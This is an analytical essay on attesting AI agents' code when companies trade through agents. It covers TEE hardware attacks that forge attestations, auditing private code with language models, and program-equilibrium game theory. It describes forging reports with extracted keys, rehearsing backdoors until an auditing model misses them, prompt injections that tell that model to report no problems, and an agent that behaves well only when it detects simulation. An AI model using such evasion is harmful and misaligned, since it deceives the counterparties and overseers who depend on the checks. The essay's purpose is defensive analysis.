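Sharif also reports a survey of more than 1,900 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used connection standard, in which 99.4% had no cryptographic identity verification. Sharif is proposing a remedy, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, most of these servers are far from being able to attest their code.

### Who vouches for the measurement

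In the simplest arrangement, the supplier's own server hashes the agent and signs the result with a key on its disk. Any administrator who can use the key could sign the audited measurements while running another agent, in a few minutes and for free, and the manufacturer could not tell. Sharif similarly argues that an agent signing with a key it generated itself gives the other side no basis for accepting its claims. Such reports are still useful inside one company, for instance to find a server that has missed an update.

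The supplier could instead have its certificate authority sign a statement that the server runs a particular build. The authority's key is probably better protected than a key on an ordinary server, so a rogue administrator might need days of work and a colleague's help to misuse it. But the supplier runs the authority, so if the company wants to deceive the manufacturer, it only has to tell its staff to sign a false statement.

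An independent authority would have a reputation to lose, but it would need a way to find out what is running on the supplier's server. If it inspects the server once a quarter, the supplier can install a different agent the day after an inspection. If it checks hardware evidence, it becomes a verifier in the RATS sense, and its statement is only as reliable as that evidence.

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody needs to watch the server. The supplier runs the agent's program in a special environment that produces the answer along with a mathematical proof that a program with a given hash turned a given input into a given output. Binding Agent ID (BAID), a research design, uses this approach and treats the program as the agent's identity. To forge a proof, the supplier would have to break the underlying cryptography, which nobody knows how to do with realistic resources, or find a mistake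 in the software that creates or checks the proofs. Finding a mistake would be much easier, though how much depends on the software.

Even for an honest agent, producing a proof takes far more computation than running the program, which is a serious obstacle for a model with billions of weights. A design could limit the proof to the ordinary program around the model, but then the proof wouldn't establish which model chose the agent's actions.

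Whoever creates the proof normally has to hold the input data, in this case the drawings. The supplier could prove that the audited program processed the drawings correctly and still keep a copy on another disk, because the proof covers only that one computation. Such a proof would be better suited to showing that the agent calculated a refund according to the agreed rules. With a TEE, the manufacturer can encrypt the drawings to a key that exists only inside the protected area.

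The hardware maker is a good choice to do the vouching because it has no interest in the price of valve housings. It could lie by certifying a signing key that isn't in any of its chips, perhaps under pressure from a government. This would be technically easy and hard to detect, but discovery would endanger a business worth far more than this order. The protection also has little effect on performance. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which a protected graphics processor handled 4% to 8% less work than an unprotected one, with a smaller loss for larger batches. A more serious danger than the maker lying is that someone with access to the machine gets round the protection or extracts a key from it.

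### Attacks on the hardware

A TEE has to encrypt the data it keeps in memory, because the memory chips are separate from the processor. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks on this encryption. All three require someone to open the server and attach a small device to its memory.

Battering RAM was the cheapest attack. KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the work, says the device costs less than €50 and needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, the attack could read and alter memory protected by Intel's SGX and falsify attestations for SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. The device works only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory, though SecurityWeek reported that the researchers thought a more advanced version might work with the newer DDR5.

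WireTap, which also targeted DDR4 servers, cost about $1,000. Keysight reports that its forged evidence was indistinguishable from that of a genuine SGX enclave.

The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5 with an attack called *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). They report building the equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose trust status was still fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any report for SGX or for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, without running the software in a TEE.

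The team also extracted a signing key from software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. That key belonged to the software, not to AMD's attestation system, but a similar leak could defeat the exchange between the two agents. If the supplier obtained the sales agent's channel key, it could take over the connection, and the processor's evidence would still be genuine.

The researchers presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in a different computer as if it were their own, which let them run AI workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's check. This is the relay attack applied to one component of a machine. The forged evidence from the main processor made it possible, because an uncompromised main processor would have helped protect the graphics processor's data.

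Anyone who extracts an attestation key can forge reports, which makes the protocol's other safeguards much less useful. The forger receives the purchasing agent's nonce, adds the dishonest agent's channel key and the audited measurements, and signs the report. The verifier then finds a valid certificate chain and correct values in every field. The forger can produce any number of reports with one key until the chip maker learns of the leak and revokes the key.

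Chuang and colleagues tested the consequences on systems in use. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars each month. A malicious operator there could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. The researchers could also obtain the master key that protects all confidential contracts on Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million.

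Networks of this kind are probably the closest existing parallel to trade between unknown agents. Many let any machine join, wherever it is, if it presents a valid attestation. The researchers describe a clear gap between this use and the hardware's threat model, which relies on a data centre operator for physical security.

#### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD both say their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail*, published on 28 October 2025, says the new research does not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, published the same day, says the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives a similar answer to a group including researchers from KU Leuven. According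 to SecurityWeek, Intel did point out that some of its Xeon processors have an additional memory-encryption feature that can help, and it urged customers to protect their machines physically.

A quick fix seems unlikely. Server processors gave up some of the memory protection of earlier desktop SGX to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption of existing processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future. However, The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of TEE.fail outside the laboratory when the research came out.

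AMD has since shown that it will sometimes fix a problem it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), dated 11 August, describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, the part of the chip that signs SEV-SNP attestations. AMD had already released updates for the affected server processors in November and December 2025, as an extra layer of defence. The advisory also lists an information bit with each update, apparently so that a verifier can tell from the evidence whether a machine has the update. A manufacturer that relied on AMD hardware would want its verifier to require the updated versions.

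Another attack published in 2026, Fabricked, uses only software, so the usual defence of restricting physical access to servers does not stop it. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of a supposedly protected AMD virtual machine, and forge the attestation reports that customers rely on. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. Because the attack needs only software, it should be easier to fix through updates than a weakness in the memory encryption itself.

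### When the supplier owns the server

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates who runs the chip, who secures it, and who controls the data. In a typical case, a hospital rents a server from a cloud company, chooses the software, and wants to keep its patients' records from the company's staff. The hospital can rely on the company to guard the building with some confidence, because an ordinary employee has little to gain from opening one particular server and the company could lose many customers if one did.

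The data are the manufacturer's drawings, but the supplier chose the software and may also own the server. If it does, the party under suspicion is also responsible for physical security. It can open the machine and work on it for as long as it needs, with no intruder for anyone to notice. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this in the RATS architecture, saying that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns.

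The attack also costs little compared with what is at stake. Suppose a dishonest supplier pays a specialist £15,000 (an invented figure) to carry out TEE.fail on its server. Even with the equipment, which costs under $1,000, the supplier would spend less than half of one £40,000 deposit. The same key would work on the next customer, so a supplier planning to defraud dozens of manufacturers could easily afford the attack.

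Many dishonest suppliers would probably choose a simpler fraud than forging an attestation. The deposit never passes through the TEE, so a supplier with a genuine attestation can take the money and refuse to return it. Forging an attestation makes more sense for stealing information that would otherwise stay inside the TEE. For example, if the two agents had agreed to erase the drawings if the deal fell through, a supplier with a forged attestation could keep and sell them.

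One response is to verify where the hardware is. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, operators of TEE-based systems appeared to be moving towards checking that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. A stricter version accepts only specific processors known to be in physically secure places. Either rule would prevent the supplier from carrying out the attack in its own building, so it would need help from someone inside the data centre.

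Location checks require the manufacturer to trust the cloud company as well. For a £40,000 deposit, that is probably reasonable, because a large cloud company would risk far more than the deposit by helping with the fraud. Fabricked shows that the company, or an intruder who controls its systems, may still have the technical means to do so. Location checks also exclude suppliers that run their agents on their own hardware, and they give a few large companies influence over who can trade with whom, which is close to the dependence on shared platforms that ARIA hopes to avoid.

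If the manufacturer does accept a server in the supplier's own building, it should treat a valid attestation as weaker evidence. It rules out an accidental mismatch and a casual lie by an administrator, but the manufacturer cannot use it to tell an honest supplier from a dishonest one that has spent $1,000 on equipment and found someone who knows how to use it.

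## What a counterparty can infer from a code identity

Even if the supplier's evidence is genuine and the measurements cover every component of its sales agent, a verifier can confirm only that "something with this digest" is running when the agent is private, according to *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026).

The manufacturer therefore needs a fact about the build that is more likely to be true of an honest supplier's agent than of a dishonest one's. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a fact:

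odds of honesty afterwards = odds beforehand × P(fact | honest) / P(fact | dishonest)

Suppose the manufacturer is 80% confident that the supplier is honest, which is odds of 4 to 1. With both the deposit and the drawings at stake, it needs 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. To get there, it needs evidence that is 4.75 times as likely for an honest supplier as for a dishonest one. Every program has a hash, so a hash alone is equally likely for both and leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

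### Rebuilding a program from its source

The most direct way to learn about a build is to read its source code, which a compiler turns into the executable that the TEE measures. If the supplier publishes the source, the manufacturer can look for code that copies drawings. It also has to establish that the measured executable came from that source.

If the manufacturer compiles the source and compares hashes, they usually differ even when everyone is honest, because build tools insert dates and folder names into the executable or process files in varying order. The developer can remove these differences with a *reproducible build*, which fixes the compiler and library versions, the dates and the file order, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same executable, byte for byte. The manufacturer can then compute the expected measurement itself and compare it with the evidence.

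The messaging service Signal has used this method since 2017 for the server program that finds which of a user's contacts are on Signal. The program runs in an SGX enclave, its source is public, and anyone can rebuild it to check the measurement that the app expects.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple enters the measurements of each production release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and a user's device sends data only to servers that attest to a listed release. Apple publishes the software as compiled images, with source code for only some of the security-critical parts. Outsiders can check the measurements by deriving them from the published images, but to learn what the rest of the software does, they have to analyse compiled code, which is much slower than reading source.

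Rebuilding also misses any library that a program may load from the surrounding system when it runs, as Imamura points out. Somebody can replace that library without changing the program's hash, so the platform has to measure the library separately.

### The dilemma of the private agent

The supplier has good reasons not to publish its sales agent. Its system prompt might say "accept 12% less if the customer mentions a rival". Once that is public, every customer will mention a rival. Competitors could copy the agent, and attackers could write messages aimed at the exact wording of its instructions. If the supplier keeps everything private, though, the manufacturer is back to a hash that it cannot interpret. (Disclosure has its own strategic benefits when programs can reason about each other's source.)

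One compromise is to publish only the part that protects the counterparty. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* publishes the guardrail and keeps the agent secret. In its tests, running inside a TEE made the guardrail and the agent's replies 25% to 38% slower. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the same agent.

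The guardrail itself was weaker. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also practise getting past it in private. According to the paper, nobody should advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

For the drawings, the supplier could instead publish the program that stores, opens and deletes customer files, and keep its pricing instructions secret. This works only if the secret part cannot override the public part. *Proof-of-Guardrail* suggests restricting the private agent to prompts and other files that the computer cannot execute. The manufacturer could then check that no tool can send a drawing outside the supplier's company, whatever pricing instructions the prompt contains.

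### Audits bound to a hash

If the supplier will not publish even that much, it can show its files to an auditor in confidence. The auditor then signs a statement that lists the hash, the checks it made and what it found. The auditor should compile the executable itself, because otherwise the supplier could show it clean source code and deploy a different program.

A signed audit is only as good as the auditor, and the signature doesn't show that anyone opened the files. Imamura raises this objection to earlier credential schemes and proposes replacing the auditor's word with two public programs, each running in a TEE. One is an *attestable builder*, an idea that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. It compiles the private source S with build settings C and signs

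(H(S), H(C), m)

where m is the measurement of the resulting executable. The other, an *attestable auditor*, runs automated checks on the same source and signs

(H(S), H(C), H(X), T, V)

X is any private supporting material, such as a mathematical proof, T is the public description of the checks, and V is the verdict. The manufacturer confirms that H(S) and H(C) match in the two certificates, and that m matches the measurement in the sales agent's live evidence. It can then conclude that the running agent came from source code that received verdict V under checks T, without seeing the code. The build doesn't have to be reproducible, because the builder's certificate ties the source to the executable.

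The value of V depends on the checks. *Fuzzing*, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong with those inputs. A formal proof covers every input, but only for the stated property and assumptions. The supplier can also run twenty audits and show the manufacturer only the one it passed. To address this, Imamura says the relying party should specify which checks it requires. For the manufacturer, a useful check would be an analysis of whether confidential input can reach an untrusted output.

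The prototype does much less than that. It checks the syntax of a Python script inside SGX and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It demonstrates only the creation of an audit certificate.

The supplier shouldn't host the builder or the auditor, since an attack like TEE.fail would let the supplier forge both certificates. Imamura recommends a neutral host such as a cloud company. If the chip maker revokes the firmware under which a certificate was issued, somebody has to repeat the build or audit. If the build isn't reproducible, repeating it may produce a different hash, and the supplier would then have to redeploy its agent.

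### Attesting a property instead of a build

An auditor's verdict still applies to only one exact build. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed *semantic remote attestation*, which focuses on the behaviour the counterparty cares about. A trusted virtual machine (here, a program that runs and supervises other programs) attests to properties of the code it is running. The manufacturer would need to recognise only the virtual machine. If that machine could establish that the sales agent connects only to permitted addresses, the supplier could correct a spelling mistake or change its discounts without a new reference value. The virtual machine can attest only to properties it can check or enforce, which do not include whether the agent will misuse drawings.

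Later systems apply the idea to AI models. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) mainly targets classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. It trains, tests or runs a model inside SGX and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A provider can use it to prove that a particular model reached a given accuracy on a particular test set, or gave a particular answer. Outside certifiers have to judge whether the test set is any good. Duddu and colleagues expect the attestation to add negligible overhead where a model already runs in a TEE. For comparison, they cite a zero-knowledge system that needed 72 seconds for one pass over the training data of a very simple model.

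*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) deals with a model company and an auditor that don't trust each other. The company encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts its test questions, and only the TEE can decrypt both. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The auditor never sees the weights, and the company can't train its model on the questions. A user can later check that an answer came from the model with that score.

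The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors and answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor. In the detailed prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on a graphics processor, or about 48 times as much. The headline figure is only 21.7 times, which matches the same test on ordinary processors without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues think that graphics processors with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

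The design also lets a company test a compressed model and deploy the full one, so the score can come from a different model than the one in use. A certificate proves that one model came from the other, but users have to assume that the two behave alike.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use a graphics processor with TEE support and cover more of a language model's life, including fine-tuning, evaluation and whole chat sessions. Training data presented a particular difficulty, because there is often too much to fit in protected memory and the training program reads it in random order. An ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M hashes each record together with its position, and multiplies the results:

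M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

The multiplication takes place in a finite number system, so M stays a fixed size. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, reading the records in random order gives the same M. Replacing a record or moving it to another position changes M.

These measurements made fine-tuning in a TEE at most a few per cent slower. With Llama-3.1-8B, a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227, about 13% longer. The stated overhead of under 11% is therefore slightly too low for this case, and it excludes the overhead of the TEE itself. Proving a single inference took 43.3 seconds, three times as long as the 14.5 seconds needed to run it, mostly because PAL\*M hashed the model's weights again.

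With these systems, the supplier could prove that its model passed a confidentiality test, if a suitable one existed. The proof would not establish how well passing the test predicts the model's later conduct.

### A language model as the auditor

A fixed test cannot easily answer questions such as whether an agent contains a backdoor, because the answer depends on what the code is for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes using a language model to assess the code instead. The supplier loads its private code into a TEE, where the model checks it for backdoors, known vulnerabilities and unsafe dependencies and produces a score. The TEE signs the score together with the hash of the code. When the manufacturer later meets the sales agent, it checks that the agent's live evidence contains the same hash.

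Allen and colleagues prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof for two reasons. First, a proof about a file doesn't show that the agent on the other end of the connection is running that file, whereas an attested hash does. Second, properties such as "has no backdoor" are very hard to express in the form such proofs require, and a language model's flexibility helps with this. If the model reads source code and the TEE later measures an executable, the scheme also needs something like the attestable builder to connect them.

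An earlier, more cautious version of this idea appears in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), which suggests that a public model could check private code during attestation and calls the result a "soft guarantee". Some evidence supports this caution. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (2026) compares asking a model for an overall trust score with asking it a series of yes-or-no questions and combining the answers by a fixed formula. It concludes that the overall score isn't reliable enough to use alone.

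#### Who vouches for the inspecting model

The inspecting model has its own hash, and the manufacturer needs a reason to trust that build too. Publishing the model's weights lets anyone confirm which model did the inspection and test it on code with known backdoors. A second language model could inspect the first, but somebody would then have to vouch for the second. In practice, the chain of inspections has to end with people who have tested a model widely enough to estimate how often it is wrong.

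Publishing the model also lets the supplier run its own copy and revise a hidden backdoor until the model misses it. If the model misses any one version 5% of the time, independently of the others, a supplier that tries 50 versions has a 92% chance of finding at least one that passes. The files could also contain a prompt injection telling the model to report that it found no problems. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), where a model in a TEE audits private files, the supplier has to plant any injections before the audit starts, because the audit record begins with a hash of the files. The supplier therefore can't adapt them to the auditor's questions, but it can still test injections in advance if it can guess the questions.

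Rehearsal could greatly reduce what the manufacturer learns from a pass. If the model passes 95% of honest agents and 20% of dishonest ones, an honest agent is 4.75 times as likely to pass, just enough for a pass to raise the manufacturer's confidence that an agent is honest from 80% to 95%. If rehearsal lets 80% of dishonest agents pass, the ratio falls to about 1.2 and a pass raises that confidence to only 83%. Allen and colleagues list resistance to code built to pass an audit as an open research question. Until somebody measures it, a good score seems more useful for finding an honest supplier's mistakes than for detecting fraud.

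### The limits of reading code

Human auditors make mistakes too, and some limits apply to every auditor. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs a drawing. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write an agent that first runs P with its output hidden and then outputs a drawing. The agent leaks the drawing if and only if P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

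The theorem does not apply to facts about a program's text, such as whether it mentions an email library. It rules out any single method that works for all programs, but an auditor may well be able to prove that a particular sales agent never emails a drawing, especially if its programmers kept it simple. It also allows for checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". Strictly, the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle try them all, but this would take far too long.

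The manufacturer can therefore reject any agent that the supplier cannot show to be safe. In *proof-carrying code*, the developer supplies a proof with the program. Checking a finished proof is routine, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it. Imamura notes that an attestable auditor could check such a proof without revealing the proof or the code. Existing methods of this kind mostly cover technical properties, such as a program not using memory it shouldn't.

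A second difficulty is that the source may not contain everything that ends up in the program. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden features. It added a secret way in when it compiled the program that checks passwords, and it added both features to any new copy of the compiler it compiled. Someone could then delete both features from the compiler's source, and the next compiler built with this one would still contain them.

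Reproducible builds alone don't reveal a corrupted compiler. If the auditor and the manufacturer both use the same one, they get the same corrupted agent and the hashes match. In the attestable-build design, a corrupted compiler inside the builder would also break the link between source and behaviour. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this called *diverse double-compiling*. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler, and any difference calls for investigation. A supplier who is after a £40,000 deposit probably couldn't carry out this kind of attack, but a widely used compiler would be an attractive target for an attacker with larger aims.

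The sales agent's model weights are a more immediate obstacle. Anyone who has the weights can compute the model's response to a given message, but nobody can yet inspect them and list the messages that would make the model forward a drawing. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, but not well enough to certify that it has no harmful responses, so an audit of the weights consists mostly of tests.

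The program around the model is especially important because an auditor can verify some restrictions in it without understanding the weights, such as a rule that prevents every tool from sending files outside the company. The model could still describe a drawing in an ordinary message, so the restriction has to cover text as well as attachments. Verifying the restriction also doesn't help a counterparty judge whether the agent is negotiating honestly about a deposit.

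### Lists of approved builds

Whatever the audit method, someone has to keep an up-to-date list of the hashes that passed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current this list is. A counterparty using an out-of-date list may reject a good new version and accept an old one with a well-known flaw.

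The manufacturer could keep its own list, but it can't audit forty suppliers' agents. An industry body, an insurer or a commercial verifier could keep one for many buyers. A public log, like Apple's, would make it hard for the keeper to show different customers different lists or to remove an embarrassing entry unnoticed, but it wouldn't improve the keeper's judgement.

A list of forbidden builds is easier to maintain, and Imamura describes using one to block library versions with serious vulnerabilities. It is little help against a dishonest supplier, which can change one character in the code and get a hash that isn't on the list.

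Approved lists are hardest on small operators. If an audit costs £2,000 (an invented figure), a small supplier that updates its agent weekly pays £104,000 a year. A software company selling one agent to a thousand suppliers would pay about £104 per customer a year. The small supplier can update less often, but this delays fixes. After correcting a prompt-injection weakness, it may have to choose between an approved agent that it knows is vulnerable and a safer one that customers will reject.

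Automated audits would reduce the cost, and property attestation would allow many changes without a new list entry. A list could also approve the program and weights separately from the prompt, but a prompt can change "delete" to "keep", so somebody would still have to check the prompt. Many small suppliers would probably rent an approved agent from a large software company instead. The manufacturer would then know much more about the build it was dealing with, but a single flaw in that build could expose the drawings of every supplier's customers. Whoever keeps the list would also gain power over who can trade, as large cloud companies would under location checks.

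## Cooperation that depends on the other agent's code

Without these obstacles, the manufacturer and the supplier could each read the other agent's complete code, know that it was the code in use, and work out what it would do. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other since the 1980s, mostly without attestation in mind. Their results show how much two strangers could gain if each fully knew the other's code identity, and give a way to calculate how reliable an attestation has to be.

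The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version for the pump order, the manufacturer sends its drawings and the supplier sends a breakdown of its costs. Each agent then either *cooperates*, by using the other company's information only for this order, or *defects*, by also selling it to a competitor. The companies will deal with each other only once and nobody else will hear how they behaved, so neither has a future relationship or a reputation to protect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs (the manufacturer's come first):

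| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Manufacturer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting instead of cooperating raises the payoff of an agent's own company by 1 and lowers the other company's by 2, whatever the other agent does. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

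### Programs that recognise a copy of themselves

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the game in which each company submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. If neither company would gain by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that later writers call CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both companies submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If the supplier instead submits a program with different text, the manufacturer's CliqueBot will defect against it, and the supplier will get 1 if its program defects and 0 if it cooperates. The manufacturer is in the same position, so neither company gains by switching.

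This arrangement fails if a programmer at the supplier adds even one comment to the code. The two texts then differ, so both programs defect, even though they work in exactly the same way. Critch points out that the same thing happens if one company writes its program in C++ and the other in Python.

An agent could do the same check with hashes by getting its own measurement from its processor and comparing it with the measurement in the other agent's evidence. (It couldn't store its own hash in its code, because adding the hash would change the hash.) This would let two private agents recognise each other as copies of the same product, but it would fail after any update that only one of them had installed. The two companies would also need a single program that could both buy and sell. A list of approved hashes is more flexible, since an agent can cooperate with every build on the list.

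### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would judge the other program by what it does rather than by how its text is written. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described an idealised program of this kind, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch adapted FairBot for real computers by having it search only for proofs shorter than *k* characters.

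FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot), because it finds a short proof that the program will cooperate. Against a program that always defects (DefectBot), FairBot searches up to its limit, finds no proof of cooperation and defects. No such proof exists, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

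Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, but this is much harder to see. Each seems to depend on a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch says that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists gave a wrong answer when he first asked them, and that he did too. The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a proof system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", then it can prove *p*. Let *p* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

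1. Suppose a short enough proof of *p* exists. FairBot's search would find it, and FairBot would then cooperate, so *p* would be true.

2. The reasoning in step 1 uses only FairBot's code, so the proof system can carry it out. It can therefore prove "if *p* has a short enough proof, then *p* is true".

3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove *p* itself.

4. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

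The original theorem does not account for proof length. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, which shows that the proof in step 3 fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. His result covers any two programs that each cooperate when they find a proof that the other cooperates, even if their code and limits differ, so an added comment no longer matters. Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium, because a company could get more than 2 only with a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, and no such program exists.

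FairBot defects whenever it finds no proof that the other agent will cooperate, so it doesn't have to decide every case correctly, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle. In practice, though, there may be no proof to find. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. The supplier's sales agent contains such a network, so a FairBot would probably defect against it every time, however honest the supplier was.

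### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an alternative: run the other program and see what it does. A naive version may never finish, because the other program may run the first one, which runs the other again. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and cooperates if the simulated program cooperates.

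When two of these programs meet, every simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. On average there are (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, or 19 if ε is 5%. The innermost program cooperates outright. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up to the two real programs, which therefore always cooperate.

The price is an occasional gift to a dishonest opponent. With ε at 5%, DefectBot gets 1.1 on average instead of 1. To see why defecting still doesn't pay, suppose the other company's program cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The other company's average payoff is 1 + 2*c* − *q*, since it gains 2 when Oesterheld's program cooperates and gives up 1 when its own does. Substituting for *c* gives

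1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*

If ε is below one half, the payoff reaches its maximum of 2 when *q* is 1. The other company can therefore do no better than submit a program that always cooperates with Oesterheld's, such as a copy of it.

This design doesn't need to understand the other program, so it suits neural networks much better than FairBot does. However, the supplier has to let the manufacturer run its agent, perhaps inside a TEE to keep the code private. Nineteen runs of a large language model for one decision would also be expensive for a small order. Raising ε to 20% cuts the average to four runs but increases DefectBot's payoff to 1.4. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation. Otherwise, the sales agent could notice a missing network connection, for example, then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real exchange.

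If a haulage company joins the deal as a third party, each program has two others to simulate. With ε at 5%, every simulation then starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines the number of levels of simulation. Each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so every level has fewer levels below it and the process ends.

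### Many equilibria and incompatible designs

Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, a general result about which payoffs program equilibria can achieve. In the version given by Cooper and colleagues, a set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if it is *feasible* and *individually rational*. Feasible means that the players could produce the payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. Individually rational means that each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the table above, that minimum is 1, because an agent can always defect. The theorem also limits players to programs that are certain to finish running.

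Payoffs of 2 each and payoffs of 1 each both satisfy the two conditions. If both companies submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching, so reading each other's code hasn't helped them. Some equilibria are very unequal. For example, the supplier's program could cooperate only half the time and defect completely against any manufacturer that didn't always cooperate. A manufacturer that accepted these terms would get 1 on average, the same as from mutual defection, and the supplier would get 2.5. The theorem establishes that strangers with readable code can cooperate, but not whether they will or on what terms.

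(Cooper and colleagues show that simulation can achieve essentially all the payoffs in the folk theorem if the programs share a source of random numbers. Without one, some of those payoffs are out of reach.)

Even two well-meaning companies may choose programs that fail to cooperate with each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare the limited FairBot, which they call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). Two CUPODs defect against each other, although CUPOD sounds friendlier because it cooperates by default. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, and Löb's theorem supplies that proof just as it supplied the proof of cooperation for FairBot.

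*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved, for one proof system, the open problem of what FairBot and CUPOD do when they play each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column when the limits on proof length are large.

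| | CliqueBot | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The only pairs that cooperate are two CliqueBots and two FairBots. The outcome of some pairings is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It cooperates with FairBot only because its check for CUPOD is negative, and FairBot would have to prove that result within its length limit. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. Companies would probably have to agree on a standard design before they could rely on programs like these, much as they now agree on a protocol for encrypted connections.

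### Tournaments and experiments

In 2013 Alex Mennen organised a prisoner's dilemma tournament on the web forum LessWrong in which the programs could read each other's code. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the tournament had 21 entries. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the other program's code and acted at random.

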